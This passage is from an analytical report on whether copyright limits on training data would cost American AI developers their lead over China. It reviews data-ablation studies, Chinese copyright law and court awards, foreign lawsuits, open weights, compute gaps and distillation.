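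The authors suing Meta took this evidence to show that the company had taken something valuable and should have paid for it. The Authors Guild quoted Judge Chhabria's remark that "books make for especially valuable training data". Meta cited an expert's calculation that any single book changed Llama's performance by less than 0.06%, which was no different from random noise.

Both can be right, since a library may be worth a lot even if no single book in it is. The order in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, starts from the premise that a model's performance depends on the amount and quality of its data. The judge accepted that Meta had reason to copy whole books, though this was not his only ground for ruling in the company's favor. This evidence is awkward for developers who rely on the argument about China, because a greater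 need for books strengthens both the case for an exemption and the authors' case for payment.

Researchers outside Meta have studied Books3. *Stacked from One* (2026) found that models were worse at predicting text when their further training left out Books3, and suggested the reason was that professional authors write clear, well-organised prose. Jia and Nagaraj tested models on 12,916 books by hiding a character's name in a short passage and asking for it. They estimated that a book's presence in Books3 improved the answers of GPT models by 21% to 23%, and those of Claude, Gemini and the larger Llama by 7% to 9%.

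Sag objected in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* that this definition of performance is very narrow. The objection is fair because the test mostly measures whether a model can recall a particular book. A model that can't identify which character in *The Lightning Thief* pulled his feet onto a branch may still be excellent at writing software.

### Turning the gaps into computing power and time

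A developer with worse data could try to make up for it by training longer. Kandpal and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how much longer. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so doubling the tokens doubles the computing. Doing this raised Comma's average without programming from 58.9 to 60.6, or 1.7 points. The estimate is then:

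Doublings of computing needed = gap in points ÷ 1.7

Delay = doublings needed × time it takes a developer's computing to double

The table uses doubling times of one year, as in the earlier estimate for licence fees, and six months, which might be more realistic if better chips and methods count as well as money.

| What the developer gives up | Gap | Computing needed | Delay, doubling yearly | Delay, doubling every six months |
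|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites that object (Fan and colleagues) | None | No change | None | None |
| All unlicensed text (Comma against Llama 2) | 1.5 points | 1.8 times | 10 months | 5 months |
| All unlicensed text (Common Pile against FineWeb) | 2.9 points | 3.2 times | 20 months | 10 months |

The longest of these delays would matter in a close race, but they are very uncertain, and three considerations suggest that the delays in the last row are too long. If we count the programming tests, doubling the tokens adds 2.7 points, and the last row falls to 2.1 times the computing and a delay of 6 to 13 months. The FineWeb comparison used models trained on very little text, and another doubling would probably have raised their scores by more than 1.7 points. Comma's second trillion tokens repeated its first, so fresh text would have helped it more.

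However, the loss in capability could be much larger at frontier scale than any small experiment suggests. More computing helps only if a developer has enough text to train on, and a frontier developer limited to the Common Pile would not have enough.

Few plausible rulings would require a developer to give up all unlicensed text. In most cases, the developer could still buy or license books and newspapers, which the Comma models were trained without.

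### Why small experiments may mislead

Fan and colleagues' models had 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models. Larger models memorize more of their training data, so they may gain more from a rare book or a specialist article. Fan and colleagues also warned that their models were too weak to test scientific reasoning. But a frontier developer has many more sources that could make up for a missing one, so the results could either understate or overstate how much frontier models depend on the disputed data.

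The benchmarks in these experiments may also understate the value of books. Most use short questions, often multiple choice, which would miss much of that value if books mainly help a model follow an argument over hundreds of pages or write well.

The effects of the kind of data and the amount can also be hard to separate. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), accuracy was 1.2 percentage points lower after fine-tuning on only the 1,431 permissively licensed articles than after fine-tuning on the full set of 2,657. The smaller number of articles could explain the whole difference.

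We can't estimate the effect of losing many sources by adding up the effects of losing each one alone. If a newspaper, a blog and an encyclopedia all report the same fact, a model can still learn it when any one of them is removed, but not when all three are. Experiments that remove only news, or only objecting websites, therefore suggest that those losses do little harm, but they provide little evidence about the effect of a rule against all unlicensed text.

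### Images, music and video

Licensing is easier for image and music models, because a few record companies and stock agencies control much of the training material. *Dream machine* (2026), a draft book on AI and the creative economy, lists several products that rely on licences. Adobe trained its Firefly models on its own stock library, openly licensed material and works in the public domain. Bria licensed images and video from partners including Getty Images and Alamy, and Moonvalley trained its Marey video model on licensed footage.

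These companies show that models trained on licensed data can be good enough to sell, although not necessarily the best. Licensed data can also be hard to separate from disputed data. Adobe has acknowledged that a small share of Firefly's training images came from other companies' image generators, whose users had sold the images through Adobe's stock library.

A country that fell behind in generating songs, illustrations or most kinds of film would lose some business but little military or scientific strength. *Understanding* images and video is more useful strategically, for example in robotics, but it depends less on Hollywood films than on ordinary footage and specialised data. Training on images may also help with other skills. Xu and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on worked solutions to both image and text problems did better at mathematics than one fine-tuned on text alone,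 but the first model also had more than twice as much fine-tuning data. All of that data came from openly available datasets.

### Whether newer training methods reduce the dependence

Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning with checkable answers. The model attempts a problem several times, a program grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The developer needs problems and a way to check the answers, and few copyright owners can object to either.

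Reinforcement learning and reasoning before answering can produce larger gains than any that Fan and colleagues could attribute to the objecting websites. Reinforcement learning raised the larger Apertus 1.5 model's score on a standard mathematics test from 38.0 to 45.8. Letting the smaller model reason before it answered raised its score on a related test from 51.2 to 71.4. If progress keeps coming mainly from methods like these, each new improvement should need less new human writing.

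The method still needs a good starting model, because the program has nothing to reward if the model never solves a problem. Xu and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning to models that had been fine-tuned differently, and the one that started ahead in mathematics and reasoning kept or extended its lead. This suggests that later training does not erase differences in what a model learned earlier, though they ran each comparison only once and did not vary the disputed text.

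Synthetic data, text written by other models, raises the same difficulty. *Mimir* (2026) describes a model with fewer than two billion parameters that uses only data its developers consider permissible, much of it synthetic. It is competitive with models of up to nine billion parameters on tests of English, mathematics, programming and Danish. Microsoft's Phi-4 is a stronger example. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) notes that, according to Microsoft, Phi-4 did not train on whole copyrighted books, yet it outscored OpenAI's GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions. But GPT-4o wrote much of Phi-4's training text, and OpenAI is in court over how it trained its own models.

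Even Apertus depends on such models to some extent. Its developers used worked solutions written by larger models, and they used a Chinese model, Qwen3.6, to judge Apertus's answers during part of post-training. These projects therefore show that a developer can build a capable model without copying disputed books itself, but not that anyone could have done so if no earlier developer had copied those books.

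A company that already has a strong model may have enough data without the disputed works, because it can use the model to write new training text and solve practice problems. It would keep that model after a ruling against future training on unlicensed works, unless a judge also ordered the model destroyed. A start-up would have to license data, use an open model or train on the output of a competitor's model, but the leading American developers' terms of service forbid customers to use output to build rival models.

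## Whether Chinese developers face less legal risk, and what else sets the gap

Chinese developers face less legal risk at home than American developers do, though not always when they sell abroad. Chinese law does not give them the unfettered access to copyrighted data that OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 they would surely have. On paper, it leaves less room than American law to train on works without permission. But Chinese courts have awarded tiny sums in AI cases, and none appears to have made a developer pay for the works in a large model's pretraining data.

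### What Chinese law says about training

American judges can extend fair use to a new technology by weighing four factors. China's Copyright Law instead lists twelve uses that need no permission, such as private study and quotation, and otherwise allows only those that another law or regulation names. Text and data mining is not on the list. The law firm Han Kun, in *AI 纠纷解决（二）* (2026), concluded that training hardly fits any of the twelve, and that a developer who stores works in a dataset is legally copying them. The firm argued that works held only briefly in a computer's memory should not count as copies, but developers normally keep their datasets, so that argument would excuse only part of what they do. Long, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property 2026*, called the risk of infringement real and warned developers not to assume that training is exempt.

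The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) also require companies to respect intellectual property when they select training data and to use data from lawful sources. Companies must tell inspectors where the data came from, according to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026). The measures cover only services offered to the public in China, so they do not apply to research before a launch.

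Two national standards from 2025 are more detailed. Under them, developers should record the web addresses they collect from, sign contracts for data they buy, follow the licences on open datasets and leave out pages whose owners use robots.txt to refuse collection. Han Kun read the standards as a general requirement to get authorisation. They are formally voluntary, but a company that needs a regulator's approval to launch has good reason to follow them.

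China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, published 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes on 7 September 2026, but they don't settle whether developers may train on unlicensed work. Judge Li Jian, who heads one of the court's divisions, told reporters that opinions on the issue differed too widely, according to Meng (2026), in *最高法发布重要《意见》*. The court's introduction to the guidance, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), calls for AI to develop both fast and steadily.

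In a commentary reported by the business news outlet Yicai (An, 2026, *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则*), Chinese court officials set out the arguments for and against exempting AI training from the need for copyright owners' permission. Supporters compared training to human learning and said that developers could not seek permission from so many scattered owners. Opponents answered that models sometimes reproduce works or compete with them, that commercial training may deserve stricter treatment, and that the statute has no room for an exemption. American judges are hearing much the same arguments.

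The guidance does add one burden for developers: those that deny infringing may have to produce evidence about their data sources and training records. But plaintiffs must generally prove fault. Zhao explained in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the court chose this rule partly to avoid discouraging innovation. The guidance is not legislation, though lower courts will give it a lot of weight.

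### What Chinese courts have awarded

The table gives the main cases, at about seven yuan to the dollar.

| Court and subject | Who was liable | View of training | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guangzhou, February 2024: Ultraman | The platform | Not addressed | 10,000 yuan ($1,400) |
| Hangzhou, September 2024, upheld that December: Ultraman | The platform, for failing to stop its users | Fair use in general | 30,000 yuan ($4,300) |
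| Shanghai, November 2025: Medusa | A user, but not the platform | Infringement by the user | 50,000 yuan ($7,100) |
| Beijing, filed in 2024: four illustrators' pictures | Undecided in 2025 | Undecided in 2025 | None yet |

In the Guangzhou case over Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, the platform had bought its image generator from another company, so the court did not consider training. In the Hangzhou case, users had uploaded Ultraman pictures to train LoRA models, small add-ons that adapt an image generator to a particular character or style. The rights holder asked for 300,000 yuan and the deletion of the training material (CMS, *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co. Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology*). The court awarded 30,000 yuan. It ordered the platform to remove the add-ons and infringing pictures but refused to order the deletion of training data (Ma, Xu and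 Wu 2026, *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*).

The Hangzhou court reasoned that training normally extracts patterns to make new works. It would excuse training unless there was evidence that the developer wanted to reproduce a work's original expression, or that the training interfered with the work's normal use or unreasonably harmed its owner. CMS called this the first Chinese judgment to treat AI training as fair use. But the case was about users' add-ons, and the judgment does not bind other Chinese courts.

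The Shanghai court was stricter. A user had trained and shared an add-on for drawing Medusa, a character in the animated series *Battle Through the Heavens*. The court ordered the user to pay 50,000 yuan but cleared the platform because it had met its duty to take down infringing material (OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025)). According to Han Kun, the court found that the user had infringed the right of reproduction by preparing the pictures and training the add-on. The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because this add-on was made to reproduce one character.

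The Beijing case is a more direct test. Four illustrators accused the developers of Trik, an image tool from the social network Xiaohongshu, of training on their pictures without consent. The case was still pending when Chambers' *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025* (2025) described it.

Chinese courts can award statutory damages of 500 yuan to 5 million yuan (about $70 to $700,000) when they cannot establish the rights holder's loss, the infringer's gain or a suitable licence fee. The maximum is higher than America's $150,000 per work, but awards so far have been close to the minimum.

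China's rules on group claims probably protect its developers more than the size of any single award does. Chinese courts can hear group claims, but outside certain securities cases owners must register to join, whereas an American class includes everyone who does not opt out. An author in China therefore usually has to come forward to receive anything, and the owners of all 482,460 books in the *Bartz* settlement would be unlikely to do so. If they did, awards of 30,000 yuan per book would total about $2 billion, more than Anthropic paid. Awards of 500 yuan per book would total about $34 million, compared with $362 million at the ordinary American minimum.

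Chinese judges can be much tougher when one technology company takes another's data. Han Kun describes a Shenzhen case in which a company scraped trading data from another platform to run a copycat service. The court awarded 19.5 million yuan, 650 times the sum awarded in Hangzhou. Since 2025, the unfair competition law has also expressly banned companies from bypassing technical barriers to take other companies' data. Chinese developers may therefore face more legal risk from big platforms than from novelists.

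### Pirated books and lenient enforcement

DeepSeek has disclosed using books from Anna's Archive, a shadow library. Its March 2024 paper on a model that reads text and images listed 860,000 English and 180,000 Chinese e-books from the site. The site's operators wrote in January 2025 that they had given about 30 companies, most of them Chinese, fast access to their collection. They were campaigning for looser copyright laws and wanted Western governments to worry about China, so their count deserves some caution.

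Meta and Anthropic also downloaded pirated books, but they had to defend themselves in court. As of August 2026, the lawsuit tracker ChatGPT Is Eating the World listed no American suit against DeepSeek. Chinese rights holders have also sought small sums. The video platform iQiyi sued MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, in early 2025 and reportedly sought about 100,000 yuan, or $14,000.

Official policy favours leniency. The president of the Supreme People's Court told China's legislature in 2026 that the courts had accurately grasped the "margin for error" in innovation (Dang (2026), in *China's top court says it treats AI cases with care*). A vice-president of Beijing's intellectual property court said in 2025 that judges should favour access to data during pretraining and protect owners more strongly once a model generates content. But a leading Chinese scholar argued that most training in the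 country does not meet the legal standard for fair use (MLex, *Chinese scholar challenges AI industry's fair-use defense in copyright debate*).

Chinese developers therefore face unsettled law too. But uncertainty delays investment mainly when developers could lose a lot, and in China the possible loss has so far been small.

Chinese developers also have legal burdens that American developers do not. Before offering a chatbot to the public, they generally need a security assessment and must register with the authorities. China's 2025 standards limit illegal or harmful material, which includes political speech the state forbids, to 5% of the data collected. Filtering data and testing answers to meet censorship rules take staff and time, and may delay a launch more than copyright does.

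### Suits and rules outside China

Chinese developers lose much of this protection when they sell abroad. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued MiniMax in California in September 2025 over its video generator, Hailuo. On 22 May 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the case, holding that the Shanghai company and its Singapore affiliate could be sued in an American court and that the studios had plausibly alleged infringement in both training and output (Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026)).

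The ruling only allowed the studios' claims to go ahead. MiniMax can still argue that it trained its model outside the United States, where American copyright law generally does not apply. The studios might also struggle to collect damages, because Chinese courts have only occasionally enforced American judgments. The studios have more power over MiniMax's sales in the United States, which a judge could restrict.

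Investors seem to have accepted the legal risk. MiniMax was worth about $3 billion when the studios sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *Disney, Universal, Warner Bros. Sue Chinese AI Startup MiniMax* (2025). It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 with the suit pending, and its shares roughly doubled on the first day. The August chart from ChatGPT Is Eating the World includes two other suits against Chinese developers, one against ByteDance and one against Kunlun Tech.

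ByteDance, which created TikTok, met resistance to its video model Seedance 2.0 before anyone sued over it. Within days of the model's launch in February 2026, Disney, Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount, Netflix and Sony Pictures sent letters demanding that ByteDance stop infringing their copyrights. The Motion Picture Association, Hollywood's trade group, followed with its first such letter to a major AI company (Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026)). The association accused ByteDance of training on studio content without permission and releasing the model without safeguards (The Decoder's *Hollywood's MPA calls Bytedance's Seedance 2.0 a machine built for "systemic infringement"* (2026)).

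ByteDance promised stronger safeguards but did not specify them, according to IP Helpdesk's *Seedance 2.0 sparks backlash* (2026). In March the technology news site The Information reported that the company had postponed Seedance's global launch because of the disputes. If so, the threat of litigation delayed a Chinese product abroad much as it had delayed Google's music generator. But ByteDance had already released Seedance in China, where it could keep improving the model.

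Article 53 of the EU's AI Act also requires Chinese developers that offer general-purpose models in Europe to have a policy for respecting copyright owners' opt-outs, wherever they trained those models (Constantin). The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it has had that power only since August 2026. No large Chinese developer was among the first companies to sign the Commission's voluntary code of practice a year earlier. European copyright law generally covers only copying in Europe, so it is uncertain how far the Act's copyright requirement can apply to a model trained in Shanghai.

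### Why open weights are harder to control

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model and run it on their own computers. A court can order a company to close a chatbot, but it cannot recall copies from thousands of users. The developer may also earn little from the released model in the United States or Europe, leaving a successful plaintiff little money to collect there.

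Rights holders could instead pursue the websites that distribute the weights or the cloud companies that run the models. They would have to show that a model contains an infringing copy of their work, or that the host is otherwise responsible for the infringement. Even if one host removed the files, another in a different country could keep offering them. In Europe, the AI Act exempts free models from some of its documentation duties, but their developers must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

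Publishing weights also helps plaintiffs, because outsiders can test an open model for memorised passages more thoroughly than a closed one. Open weights let an American start-up build a product on a Chinese model without copying any books itself, so looser enforcement in China partly helps American companies too.

### What followed in Japan and Singapore

Freedom to train is not enough to build leading models, since Japan and Singapore both allow it and neither has produced one. Japan amended its copyright law in 2018 to allow copying for data analysis and other purposes that do not involve enjoying a work's expression. This covers commercial AI training, unless it would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Singapore went further in 2021, allowing commercial data analysis of any work a company can lawfully access and preventing contracts from overriding that permission.

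Japan and Singapore both attracted AI companies. OpenAI chose Tokyo for its first Asian office in 2024, and Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up, was worth more than $2 billion by late 2025. But neither has a developer that competes with the leading American or Chinese ones. Singapore's national programme for South-East Asian languages has built its models on Meta's, Google's and Alibaba's, even though local law would let it train on a very wide range of text.

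This is decent evidence that an exception is not enough to produce a frontier developer, but it is little help in judging whether American developers would fall behind without one. Japan and Singapore have far less private capital for AI than the United States, and the best researchers often move to where the most computing power is. Nobody knows how much weaker their AI industries would be under stricter laws. Rights holders cannot use the comparison to show that licensing does no harm to AI development, because these countries would trail the United States under almost any copyright rule.

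Academic research offers a closer comparison. Handke, Guibault and Vallbé found that data mining made up a smaller share of published research in countries where scholars needed rights holders' consent. This supports the view that permission requirements discourage some lawful research. But a university department has far less money for licences and lawyers than OpenAI, and the study counted papers, not the quality of AI models.

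### How far behind Chinese models are

The best public AI models in late 2026 are American, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. Leading American developers also have stronger unreleased models, so the gap between what the two countries can build is probably wider than the gap between their public models.

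Chinese developers mostly blame the gap on a shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money. In December 2025 DeepSeek attributed its V3.2 model's narrower knowledge of the world to less computing power in training. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at less than 20%. He said that serving existing customers used up most of Alibaba's computing power, while OpenAI could devote an enormous amount to research.

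These statements are not neutral, because Chinese companies want the United States to relax its export controls, and a developer that had trained on pirated books would have little reason to mention copyright. But figures on spending and computing power support them. Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would invest at least 380 billion yuan in cloud computing and AI over three years. That is about $18 billion a year, roughly a ninth of what Alphabet and Meta together spent on capital projects in 2025. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters and China about 15%.

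The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and tightened the rules a year later. It has since allowed some sales, including sales of Nvidia's H200 chip from early 2026. Chinese companies have also rented computers abroad, bought smuggled chips and used Huawei's chips. Tencent still said in November 2025 that it would spend less than planned that year because it could not get enough chips. Export policy affects how much computing power Chinese developers can buy, so it can change the gap regardless of how American courts rule on training with books.

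### Copying from American models

Chinese developers can also benefit indirectly from American training data through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The new model picks up some of what the stronger one learned from books and articles. Microsoft trained Phi-4 in much the same way, using text from GPT-4o.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, 13 million of them by MiniMax. OpenAI has also accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. DeepSeek said in a 2025 paper that it had not deliberately distilled them for the model behind its R1 system, but acknowledged that web pages in its training data contained answers from OpenAI's models. Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial interest in limiting this competition, though Anthropic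 published specific numbers.

Distillation cannot replace pretraining. At 2,000 tokens each, 16 million exchanges would supply 32 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the 36 trillion that Alibaba used for Qwen3. Those tokens are most useful later in training, as examples of good reasoning, programming or use of software tools. Chinese developers still need enormous amounts of ordinary text, much of it from English-language websites and books.

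Even so, distillation weakens the link between copyright and the American lead. If a court ruling made American models worse, Chinese developers that train on their outputs would lose something too. Those Chinese developers would also get some of the benefit if American developers kept free use of every book. Better protection against fraudulent accounts would keep more of that benefit in the United States without taking anything from authors.

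### How large a legal drag would have to be

Suppose the lead is seven months and copyright slows only American developers. If computing budgets double every year and progress depends on them, losing a seven-month lead would require a cut of:

1 − 2^(−7/12) = 33%

If effective computing doubles every six months, the cut would have to be about 55%. Even the lower figure, a third, would take about $97 billion from the combined capital spending Alphabet and Meta planned for 2026, more than sixty times the *Bartz* settlement.

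The table compares the lead with the delays estimated earlier from licence fees and lost data. The settlement row applies the same method to a company with a budget of $72 billion, the same as Meta's in 2025.

| Legal outcome | Estimated delay | Share of a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| A $1.5 billion settlement | 11 days | 5% |
| Licences for 100 news publishers and 482,460 books | 25 days | 12% |
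| One dollar a year for each of 20 billion web pages | Nearly 6 months | 81% |
| Giving up all unlicensed text | 5 to 20 months | 71% to 286% |

The first two outcomes would not change which country leads. The third might bring the countries almost level, and the fourth could put China ahead. But no court has ordered either of the last two, and developers would probably respond by licensing the most useful works and dropping many of the rest.

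These estimates may also overstate the delay. The United States had about five times China's computing power in 2025, which is 2.3 doublings. The same method would put China 14 to 28 months behind, depending on how fast computing power doubles, but Epoch AI estimated an average gap of seven months. Chinese developers seem to have narrowed the gap with efficient methods, published research and distillation. American developers that lost data could also use more efficient methods, but they would have no stronger foreign models to distil.

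A slowdown that lasted for years would be more dangerous than a single delay. If American progress became 12% slower while Chinese progress kept its pace, a seven-month lead would disappear in about five years. A permanent ban on unlicensed training could cause such a lasting slowdown if new human writing remained essential and licences remained scarce, but a one-time payment for past copying would not.

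The largest awards could ruin one American developer without putting China ahead. If damages had bankrupted Anthropic in 2025, its creditors could have sold its models and computing contracts, and competitors could have hired its staff. Google, OpenAI and Meta would still have been working on their own models. Damages alone could give China the lead only if they crippled several American developers at about the same time, before the remaining ones could take over the staff and equipment.
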